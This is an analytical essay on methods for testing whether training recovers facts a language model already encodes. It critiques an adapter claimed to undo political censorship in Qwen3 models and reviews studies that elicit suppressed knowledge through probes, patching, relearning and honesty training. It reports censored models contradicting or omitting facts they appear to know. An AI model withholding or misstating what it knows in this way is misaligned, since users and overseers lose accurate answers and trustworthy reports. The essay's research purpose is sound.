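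The probe ranked more answer pairs correctly than any of the output scores, in all three models and for all four kinds of question. Its advantage over the best output score averaged 40% and ranged from 14% in Llama 3 8B to 57% in Gemma 2 9B. Asking the model to verify an answer worked better than measuring how likely it was to write that answer. So a margin based on an answer's own probability can understate what a model knows, and verification can show this without using the model's hidden states.

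The probe could also improve the models' answers, but only if the right answer was among the candidates. The models' ordinary replies were correct 21.2% of the time. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples raised accuracy to 23.7%, and adding the right answer to the samples when it was missing raised accuracy to 32.0%.

Part of the gap may reflect what the probe learned from its labels, because the output scores had no comparable training. For example, the correct answer to "Who makes the Volvo B58?" repeats a word from the question. A probe trained on other manufacturer questions might learn that such answers are usually right and rank "Volvo" first, even if the model contains no information about the bus. Asking about invented products would help to test this. If the probe confidently favours "Volvo" as the maker of a Volvo that doesn't exist, it is probably relying on the wording.

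Hidden states can also fail to reveal facts that a model has, because they contain only what the model computes for one prompt, not everything it has learned. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, note that probes performed poorly on models treated with one unlearning method, although other prompts could still elicit the supposedly removed information. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a fact is missing.

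### Copying hidden states between runs

A causal intervention can test whether information in a hidden state affects the output. Activation patching, for example, copies hidden states from one run into another, as Xie and colleagues did with edited facts.

In *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used patching to study withheld answers, mainly in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They gave the model questions with two options, A and B. One version of the prompt told it to answer, and the other told it to withhold the answer and refuse. When told to refuse, the model never gave the right letter, but a linear probe on its hidden states identified that letter every time.

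When Liu and colleagues copied a hidden state at one position from the answering run into the refusing run, the model gave the right answer. Copying in the opposite direction didn't make it refuse. To make it refuse, they had to replace the states at three neighbouring positions, which worked in 84% of cases. In a comparison where the prompt told the model to give the wrong letter, changing the state at one position was enough in both directions.

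Patching showed that the rest of the network would produce the answer if the state at one position changed, which the probe alone couldn't show. It also showed that refusing depends on more of the prompt than a single position. But the copied state came from a run in which the model was about to answer, so it probably brought the answer with it. The recovered answer by itself is not evidence that the refusing run contained it, so the study relies on the probe for that. A more direct test would weaken the refusal without copying in a hidden state from a run on the same question.

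Liu and colleagues also calculated the average difference between answering and refusing states. In Qwen2.5-7B, a single direction accounted for 84 to 89% of the variation between the paired runs, yet adding it often suppressed the answer without producing a coherent refusal. In the 14B and 32B versions, adding or removing the direction had little effect on behaviour. So a direction that accounts for most of the difference between answering and refusing may not control which one the model does. The study is an idealised case, because the refusal came from an instruction in the prompt and both possible answers were visible to the model. A model trained to avoid a subject might store or suppress the answer differently.

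### The same questions in the base model

The most obvious way to check a claim that training has restored a fact is to test the base model on the same question. Suppose a base model completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra", its post-trained version outputs "Sydney", and further training brings back "Canberra". Pretraining must have supplied the fact. If the base model also fails, on several wordings and with worked examples in the prompt, the claim that training uncovered an existing fact is much weaker.

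The base model's success doesn't prove that the post-trained model still had the fact. Post-training might have erased it, and the later training might have taught it again. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how suppression and erasure unfold over time. They trained small models on an artificial grammar in which every symbol had several interchangeable expansions, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only some of those expansions (three of six in the main experiment).

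The models soon stopped producing the deleted forms. But when a deleted form appeared in the input, they still treated it as equivalent to the forms they had kept, and could use it to predict what came next. They lost this ability only after far more training. The time they took to stop producing the deleted forms was inversely proportional to the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The time they took to lose the ability was inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate. Luo and colleagues attribute this later loss to random parameter movements that build up over many steps.

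A model pretrained on English and French and then fine-tuned only on English showed a similar pattern. It stopped writing French well before step 100, but its internal representation of French deteriorated only after that. The model recovered French immediately if French text returned to the training data before the deterioration, but relearned it much more slowly if the text returned afterwards. In larger models for writing code, the separation appeared only in limited cases. These experiments concern grammar, language and formatting, and a single fact may be easier to lose.

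*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) makes a related distinction for facts, between a loss of access that affects all the old facts together and a slower erosion that follows and differs from fact to fact. Retraining a model on a few of the old facts should bring back others if it has only lost access, but facts that have eroded each have to be retrained separately.

### Free replies and harder questions

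Sorting a model's free replies into true, false and declined shows whether the model has become more likely to answer. But a new fact and a new preference can both raise the share of attempted answers that are true, so free replies don't distinguish between the two.

Harder questions can show whether training supplied a fact or only made the model favour an answer it already knew. If the model already knew that Canberra is Australia's capital and merely favoured "Sydney" when asked directly, it should have done reasonably well before training on questions such as "Which lake lies at the centre of Australia's capital?" If training supplied the fact, the model should improve on these questions as well as on the direct one. Researchers can also use the reworded and negated prompts with which they test edited facts.

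These tests need a baseline from before the training, because a model that uses Canberra correctly in multi-step questions afterwards may have done so all along. The baseline is harder to measure if the model also refuses the multi-step questions or gives answers that follow an approved account. Researchers can partly avoid this by choosing questions that depend on the fact without naming the sensitive subject. The work on belief depth found that a model can pass many such tests even when training implanted the fact, so passing them after training doesn't show that the fact was there before.

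### Training on invented facts and reversed labels

Another test applies the same training to facts the model cannot know. A researcher could invent a country, name one of its cities as the capital, and train the model to rank that city above another. If the ranking flips as easily as it does for Australia, the training can create a preference without an earlier memory, so its success with "Canberra" is no evidence of one. The real and invented facts should start with similar margins.

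Researchers can reverse the labels to test whether the gains depend on the labels being correct. They train one copy of the model with the true answers labeled as preferred and another with the false answers labeled as preferred, then test both on facts that were not in the training examples. Suppose the true answer ranks first on 40% of the test questions before training, 70% after training with correct labels and 65% after training with reversed labels. Then 25 points of the 30-point gain also occur with reversed labels, and only 5 depend on the labels being correct.

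Such a result is plausible. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) first trained models to answer requests for the capitals of some countries, using only wrong answers. It then taught them the capitals of other countries through plain statements. The early training made the models substantially better at giving these new capitals when asked. Early training on currencies helped too. The models had learned how to answer that kind of request, a skill they could apply to any fact. A researcher who saw only the improvement on new questions might mistake it for recovered knowledge.

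If training on correct labels raises the probability of true answers to unseen questions and training on reversed labels lowers it, this would suggest that training had changed a general preference. The model must then have some way to tell which answers are true, or at least which ones share a feature with the true answers in the training set. In politics, that feature could be tone. If the true answer is always the one more critical of the government, the model can learn to prefer criticism without knowing what happened. The test questions should therefore include cases where the harsher account is false, and invented events for which neither account is true.

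### Retraining and relearning

Researchers have looked for hidden facts in models by testing how quickly the models relearn them, much as people often relearn a forgotten subject faster than they first learned it. If a few training steps bring an answer back, the model may never have lost it. Deeb and Roger object that this test lacks a reliable baseline. If a model recovers a fact in ten steps, we can't tell whether that is fast without knowing how many steps a model needs to learn the fact for the first time.

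They replaced it with a test that never shows the model the fact in question. They took models that had undergone unlearning, retrained them on some of the removed facts, and tested them on others that nobody could work out from the first group. One set of questions asked for the years of major events in the 20th century. Knowing when one event happened gives little help with the rest, so if the model suddenly dates the other events correctly, the dates must have been in its parameters. Their measure is

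recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

If the retrained model gets 72% of the held-out questions right and the original model gets 80%, the recovery rate is 90%. For facts from pretraining, the rate was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods tested on Llama 3 8B, provided the unlearning had not badly damaged the model's other knowledge, so the methods had mostly hidden the facts. But the rate doesn't correct for guessing. With four options, a model that had lost all the facts would still score 25%, which is a recovery rate of 31% in this example.

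One test used random birth years of invented people to check that retraining didn't teach the held-out answers. A model that had never seen these birth years was trained on four-fifths of them and reached at most 31.2% accuracy on the rest, slightly above chance. When a model first learned the birth years through fine-tuning and then underwent unlearning, two of the three unlearning methods had recovery rates below 35%. Facts added by fine-tuning are an imperfect stand-in for facts from pretraining because they may be easier to remove.

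In a harder test, they trained a model to hide the birth years of some people while still giving those of others. They froze the layers that stored the facts, so the facts had to remain in the model. Retraining on part of the hidden group raised accuracy on the rest from 35% to 83%. But a low recovery rate doesn't prove that the facts are gone, because if a model hid each fact in a separate way, uncovering one would not uncover the others.

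*Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) used a version of this test on Gemma 2 2B, retraining the model on paragraphs that discussed each erased concept but left out the direct answers to the test questions. The paper treats any recovery as a sign that the information was still there. That inference is safe only if the model can't work out the answers from the paragraphs.

*Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) tried to supply the missing baseline for relearning speed. It compared facts that a model had learned and then lost with facts it had never learned, matched for how often the model had encountered them. The model relearned the lost facts faster than it learned the others in all three repetitions of the experiment. The experiment also included facts for which the model had first learned a wrong answer. If the model also learned those faster, the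 advantage could come from practice with the question instead of memory of the answer.

Without such a comparison, a fast recovery is hard to interpret. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) suppressed a secret in a small test model and then retrained the model on it. The edited model became more than 90% likely to give the secret within one to three steps, depending on where the edit had been made, while the unedited model needed two. A probe could still read the secret from the edited model throughout, which suggests that the edit had suppressed the secret without erasing it. The step counts alone would support this conclusion only if a new secret took many more steps to learn.

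### What each explanation predicts

The following predictions assume that only one explanation applies, that any drop in refusals affects all answers equally, and that each answer is one token long. "Ranking" means the order of the true answer and its rivals. Explanations marked "=" in the same row predict the same result, so the test in that row cannot separate them.

| Test | Fact gained or regained | Known answer now favoured | Readier to answer | Confidence rescaled |
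|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin before and after | Sign can change = | Sign can change = | No change | Size changes by one factor, sign stays |
| Share of true answers among attempted replies | Rises = | Rises = | Stays the same | Can shift, but the most probable answer stays |
| True answer in the base model | Absent if new; present if lost and regained = | Present = | Present if the model knew it = | Present if the model knew it = |
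| Reworded, negated and multi-step questions | Poor before, better after | Largely right before, little change | More replies, same share right | Most probable answers stay the same |
| Probe for the specific answer, before and after | Ranking improves | Ranking already good, little change = | Little change = | Little change = |
| Same training on invented facts with equal starting margins | New facts flip no faster than invented ones; regained facts may flip faster = | Real facts flip faster = | No flips for either | No flips for either |
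| Retraining on other, unrelated facts | No gain in ranking = | True answers can rise in the ranking | More replies, same ranking = | Same ranking = |
| Reversed labels, tested on unseen facts | Same ranking = | True answers can fall in the ranking | More replies, same ranking = | Same ranking = |

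## A worked case: politically censored facts in Qwen3 models

Sanchez argues that alignment training leaves political facts in a model's hidden states but makes the model less likely to output them, and that a small network added at the end of the model, which he calls an adapter, can correct this. These tests are meant to check claims of this kind. He tried the adapter on Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and it reversed the rankings he trained it to reverse. The evidence that it uncovered suppressed knowledge is much weaker, although a separate study of other Qwen3 models gives good reason to think that those models have learned facts that they usually don't output.

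### The 31 facts and the adapter

Sanchez collected 31 true statements on nine subjects that are sensitive for the Chinese Communist Party, including Tiananmen, Xinjiang, Taiwan and the origins of COVID-19. He checked them against news reports, academic histories and human rights research. Each statement has a short context, such as "Tiananmen Square events", and false alternatives modelled on the slanted accounts that earlier censorship studies had found. The true statement for that context is that the government deployed military forces against civilian protesters in 1989. The three false alternatives describe a patriotic celebration that ended peacefully, soldiers who brought humanitarian aid, and successful negotiations.

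His score is the margin, with log-probabilities summed over all the tokens of each statement. A fact passes if its margin is positive.

The adapter, A, takes the hidden state h after the model's final layer and adds a correction to it before the model computes its logits:

h_new = h + A(h)

In the linear version, A compresses the 4,096 numbers of the 8B model's hidden state into 96 and expands them back to 4,096. This takes 2 × 96 × 4,096 = 786,432 parameters, about 0.01% of the model's size. A gated version, in which one set of 64 numbers controls how much of another set passes through, has the same number of parameters (3 × 64 × 4,096). Training changes the adapter and leaves the original model frozen.

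For each political fact in the training set, training tries to reduce a hinge loss:

loss = max(0, 1.5 − margin)

A fact with a margin of −17.56 adds 19.06 to the loss, and a fact with a margin above 1.5 adds nothing. The DPO loss falls whenever the margin grows, but this loss reaches zero only when the true statement is at least e^1.5, or about 4.5, times as probable as its best rival. To protect the model's other knowledge, Sanchez included ten general-knowledge facts as anchors. If an anchor's margin falls below 0.1, twice the shortfall is added to the loss.

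He randomly split the 31 facts into 15 for training and 16 for testing, and repeated this five times for each model and adapter.

### Results and stated limits

The adapters learned all 15 training facts at every model size. The table shows the total number of held-out facts that passed across the five splits, next to the pass rate Sanchez gives for the same models without an adapter.

| Base model | Gated adapter | Linear adapter | Without adapter |
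|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 23 of 80 (29%) | 18 of 80 (23%) | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9 of 80 (11%) | 18 of 80 (23%) | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 31 of 80 (39%) | 20 of 80 (25%) | 6.5% |

No anchor fact flipped to a false answer, and neither type of adapter was consistently better. Sanchez concludes that the adapter corrects the model's output without changing its knowledge, and that the correction partly carries over to facts outside the training set.

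He acknowledges that this evidence is limited. The held-out scores varied widely, from 0 to 9 out of 16 for the 14B model alone, and he tested only the Qwen3 family. He judged written replies informally on three questions, and warns that a better ranking doesn't guarantee that a model would write the true answer. He says earlier versions of the study found no effect because a programming error silently set every gradient to zero. Gradients determine how training changes each parameter, so the adapter never learned anything.

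The perfect score on the training facts is unsurprising, because the adapter has more than 50,000 parameters for each of the 15 facts and its loss directly rewards the score that the test measures. Similarly, the ten anchors show only that training can preserve ten chosen rankings. Testing whether the adapter damages the rest of the model's knowledge would require other general-knowledge facts that were kept out of the loss.

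In an earlier test of this method, Sanchez trained an adapter for Qwen3-4B-Base on five facts about subjects such as content moderation and financial fraud, and the average margin rose from −8.30 to 199.69. A log-probability can't be greater than zero, so the highest-scoring false statements must have averaged −199.69 or lower. By comparison, a sentence of 20 tokens that each have a probability of 10% scores −46. Most of the gain therefore probably came from making the false statements extremely improbable. The work on preference training found that this can happen without the true statement becoming any more probable.

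### What could have censored a base model?

Sanchez presents the problem as one of alignment training, but his main results come from base models, which have had no post-training. If Qwen3-8B-Base ranks an official account above the true one, Qwen3's own preference or refusal training can't be the reason.

Pretraining might have produced the same ranking. The official account may be more common in the training text, or Qwen3 may have learned it from text generated by an older model. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, Alibaba's team trained the base models partly on trillions of tokens generated by Qwen2.5 models, including textbooks, question-answer pairs and instructions. The team also used Qwen2.5 to clean up text extracted from PDF files, and labelled more than 30 trillion tokens for properties including safety, to help filter and mix the data.

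In Frank's tests, Qwen2.5-7B gave heavily slanted answers to sensitive questions in Chinese. If post-trained Qwen2.5 models wrote some of the new text, they could have passed that slant on to Qwen3 before its post-training began. The technical report does not describe any political filtering or give the share of the generated text that concerned politics.

A base model that learned an official account in this way may or may not have also learned the true one. To find out whether post-training suppressed anything, Sanchez would have to score the same 31 facts in the base and post-trained versions of each model, but he reports no such comparison.

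### Different framings or different facts

His main evidence that the base model has the knowledge is a difference between four levels of "intensity". He reports the pass rate and average margin for each level in Qwen3-8B-Base. He also lists the margin for every fact, and the last column is calculated from those margins.

| Level | Facts passed | Reported average margin | Average of the listed margins |
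|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 8 of 9 | 3.95 | 3.51 |
| Pointed | 2 of 9 | −4.42 | −3.40 |
| Accusatory | 3 of 8 | −2.30 | −2.28 |
| Provocative | 1 of 5 | −6.18 | −6.51 |

Sanchez concludes that the model expresses or suppresses the same knowledge depending on the framing. But the facts differ in the examples he prints. The neutral statement about Tiananmen is about the army's deployment in 1989, while the provocative one is that China censors discussion of the massacre and removes references to it. A model could easily have learned the first and not the second. To test framing, he would need to state one fact in four tones and word the competing statements to match each time.

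The pass rate also drops only once, after the neutral level, rather than falling steadily. Across the other three levels, 6 of 22 facts pass (27%), compared with about 25% expected from choosing at random among four statements. The accusatory statements about Tiananmen and Xi Jinping have margins of 12.22 and 10.77, so strong criticism doesn't always prevent the model from ranking the truth first.

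Some margins are far below zero, but wording can produce large differences too. The provocative statement about Tiananmen, which failed by 17.56, begins with "Discussion", while two of its three rivals begin with "The". If the model gave "The" a probability of 20% as the first word and "Discussion" 0.1%, the true statement would be 5.3 behind those two rivals before it mentioned anything political. It is also longer than two of its rivals, with 15 words against 12 and 13 (the third also has 15), and Sanchez does not adjust for length.

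Another provocative statement, that the party requires religions in China to undergo "sinicization", failed by 10.23. Chinese leaders promote that policy in public, so a tendency to repeat the official account would not obviously lower the statement's probability.

The neutral facts are better evidence of knowledge. Choosing at random among four statements would get at least eight out of nine right only about once in 9,000 attempts. The true statement about the army at Tiananmen ranked first by 17.96, even though it is at least as long as each alternative. Qwen3-8B-Base therefore seems to have learned several of these facts, and it ranks them first even without the adapter.

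### Two baselines for the same model

The listed margins show Qwen3-8B-Base passing 14 of the 31 facts (45%) without an adapter, but the baseline for the held-out facts is 6.5%. A random selection of 16 facts should include about seven of the 14 that pass, so the two figures can't both come from scoring the same model in the same way.

Whether the 8B adapters helped depends on which baseline they are compared with. With the adapters, the model ranked the truth first for 11% and 23% of the held-out facts. Both results are higher than the 6.5% baseline, but they are only about half of the 45% baseline or less.

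Sanchez describes the 6.5% as an average over the five splits. Five tests of 16 facts give 80 results, so the average would be a multiple of 1.25%, such as 6.25% or 7.5%. But 2 out of 31 is 6.45%, which suggests the figure comes from scoring the whole set once. The figure is also identical for all three models, which would be a surprising coincidence.

One possible cause is that the adapter code used the wrong matrix to turn the final hidden state into logits. Sanchez writes that he used the embedding matrix, which turns input tokens into vectors. Some models use one matrix for both jobs, but Alibaba's configuration file for Qwen3-8B specifies two separate matrices, and the *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives the same design for the 14B model. If the adapter code used the embedding matrix with these models, its logits would differ from the models' own. The 45% comes from what he calls a "native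 forward pass", which would use the correct matrix.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the 4B model does use one matrix for both jobs and has the same 6.5% baseline. Sanchez's formula for the logits also omits the rescaling that models of this type normally apply to the final hidden state first. If his code omits it too, all three sizes would be affected, but he may have left it out only when writing the formula. The discrepancy remains unexplained, but he has released his training scripts, so someone could score the 31 facts both ways, with no adapter, and compare each fact's margins.

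If he did use the wrong matrix for the larger models, the error affects more than the baseline. He would have trained the adapter to correct rankings the real model never produced, and even the perfect scores on the training facts would be weak evidence about the model's normal output.

### Held-out scores and random choice

Across all three models and both adapters, 119 of the 480 held-out tests passed (24.8%), almost exactly the rate expected from choosing randomly among four statements. The gated adapter for the 14B model passed 31 of its 80 tests and the gated adapter for the 8B model passed nine, where random choice would give about 20. Each set of 80 tests reuses the same 31 facts, so the 80 results are not independent.

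The chance rate may be lower than 25%, because a sum of log-probabilities favours short statements. In the two examples that Sanchez prints in full, the true statement is the longest of the four or ties for longest. A scorer that assigned every word the same log-probability would fail both. If the other facts have the same pattern, a baseline of 6.5% needn't reflect a preference for official accounts, and the adapter could raise the pass rate just by weakening the penalty for length.

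Even a clear improvement on the held-out facts could come from a change in tone. In the examples, the false statements include words such as "patriotic", "successful" and "comprehensive", while the true ones describe detention, censorship and military force, so making praise less probable could be enough to make some true statements more probable than the false ones. The random splits also weaken the test because they can put facts about the same subject in both the training and test sets. Holding out whole subjects, such as every statement about Tibet and Xinjiang, would be a harder test.

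### Replies from the 14B model

Sanchez also had a post-trained 14B model generate replies to questions about Tiananmen, Xinjiang and criticisms of the party. The replies were incoherent when he applied the adapter at every token position, but coherent and, in his judgement, less censored when he applied it only at the position where the model was predicting the next token.

He says the difference arises because the adapter's changes at earlier positions enter the model's cache, the stored vectors that attention reads when it processes later tokens. That doesn't fit the design he describes, in which the adapter comes after the final layer. No layer reads the adapter's output, and the next token depends only on the hidden state at the last position, so the two methods should make the same predictions. Either the code puts the adapter somewhere else or another difference between the two runs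 caused the failure.

The replies are ambiguous. Without the adapter, the model called the details of 1989 "complex and sensitive" and referred the user to reliable historical sources. With the adapter, it described widespread protests by citizens with political, social and economic concerns. The second reply is more informative, but the quoted passage mentions neither soldiers nor deaths.

On Xinjiang, the original reply was vague but listed human rights among the issues. The adapted reply mentioned counter-terrorism and official statements, which Sanchez interprets as acknowledging the controversy more directly. But counter-terrorism is the Chinese government's justification for its policies there, so the reply may have become more slanted. Sanchez prints no excerpt for the question about the party.

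He also tried an adapter that changed the logits directly. It produced repeated nonsense, so he infers that hidden states are the right place to intervene. But an adapter placed after the final layer can affect the next token only by changing the logits, so a suitable correction to the logits could have the same effect. The failure may be specific to the 19-million-parameter adapter he trained.

Steering vectors, which shift the hidden state in one fixed direction, failed on all five content-moderation and fraud facts in 30 settings. Sanchez takes this as a sign that censorship is too entangled for one direction to capture. However, the comparison favoured the adapter because he had trained it on those same five facts.

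### Evidence of retained knowledge in other Qwen3 models

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) provide better support for his premise that Qwen3 models contain knowledge of suppressed facts. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, they tested two post-trained models, Qwen3-32B and the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, and graded what the models wrote instead of comparing the probabilities of prepared statements.

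The researchers began with 960 questions on 12 sensitive subjects and kept the 90 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, with a limit for each subject. To get the true answers, they collected 20 replies to each question from GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model without this censorship, and split them into individual facts. Another model checked these facts, and each had to appear in at least three replies. The final list has more than 1,500 facts. For a question about how people in China remember Tiananmen, it includes candles, the Goddess of Democracy and the image of Tank Man.

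An automatic grader separated refusals from answers, then recorded whether each answer mentioned, omitted or contradicted each fact. The Qwen3 models often made false claims but sometimes answered the same kind of question truthfully. Details such as the Goddess of Democracy are hard to guess, so even an occasional correct answer is good evidence that a model has learned them. The rate of false answers is less informative, because Casademunt and colleagues chose questions that produced false answers, and preferred those that the model sometimes answered truthfully to those it always refused.

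Training on examples of honesty unrelated to the sensitive subjects made the largest difference. Over ten replies per question, it raised the share of facts that Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking revealed from 26% to 73%. A fact counted only if the replies stated it correctly more often than they contradicted it. The training examples contained none of these facts, so the model must have learned them already. Some examples originally came from Western models, but those written by the censored models themselves generally worked better, so the facts can't have come from a Western model either. Longer replies could explain part of the increase, but a model can't reliably produce a fact it hasn't learned.

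The models could also identify many of their own false answers. When Casademunt and colleagues showed a model one of its earlier replies as if another model had written it, the model judged the reply's accuracy almost as well as GPT-4.1 mini did. Asking a model directly whether it had just said anything false or biased was less reliable. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking reported errors more often after truthful replies than after untruthful ones.

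Probes trained on unrelated true and false instructions also detected many of the false replies. They did about as well as the model's own judgements in Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking and somewhat worse in Qwen3-32B. This suggests the hidden states encode something about whether a reply is true. However, the test left out replies where the different measures of honesty disagreed, which made the task easier. A model might also flag an answer as false because it sounds like propaganda rather than because its facts are wrong, so the specific details the models revealed are stronger evidence.

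These results show that post-trained Qwen3 models can retain political facts that they usually omit or contradict. The results don't show when in training this behaviour began, because Casademunt and colleagues did not compare the models with their base versions. The researchers also did not test any of the models or facts that Sanchez used. Their work makes his premise more plausible, but it is not evidence that his adapter recovers the facts.

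They also found that training on ordinary chat examples made the models more truthful, though less so than the honesty examples did, while training on the same questions with answers written by DeepSeek made them less truthful. Since unrelated training can move political answers in either direction, Sanchez needs to compare the adapter with one trained on, say, 15 facts about chemistry.

### Which explanation fits the adapter?

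The adapter may have learned new associations for the 15 facts it trained on. It has enough capacity to store them, and the loss falls as each true statement's log-probability rises relative to the competing statements, whether or not the frozen model already encodes the fact. Training the adapter on invented events with the same starting margins would show whether its success depends on facts the frozen model already encodes. Newly learned facts are unlikely to explain any gains on the held-out statements, except where a training statement contains part of the answer.

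A change of preference is the most plausible explanation for the training facts that the model already knew. The loss acts directly on the ranking, and the neutral facts show that Qwen3-8B-Base had learned at least some of the history. However, the adapter may have learned only to prefer a critical tone. Sanchez could test this with new questions where the harsher statement is false, and with a copy of the adapter trained on reversed labels. To establish that the model knew the other facts, Sanchez would also have to ask the base model reworded and multi-step questions before training.

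Greater readiness to answer doesn't explain the rankings well. A uniform drop in refusals would leave the margins unchanged, and a base model continuing a title such as "Tiananmen Square events" is unlikely to refuse. But Sanchez did not include refusals or deflections among the candidates, so he couldn't detect a change in refusals that affected only some statements. Readiness to answer is consistent with the 14B model's reply about Tiananmen, which changed from a deflection to a description. He could test this by sampling replies on all 31 facts with and without the adapter. Graders who don't know which replies used the adapter would then sort them into true, false and evasive.

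Rescaled confidence is unlikely to have put all 15 training facts in the right order in every split. It could still have flipped some held-out facts, because temperature can change the order of answers that are many tokens long, as these statements are. Facts with small margins are the most likely to flip this way, such as the neutral statements on Tibet (0.27) and internet censorship (0.49). Rescoring the original models at several temperatures would show how many facts flip without an adapter.
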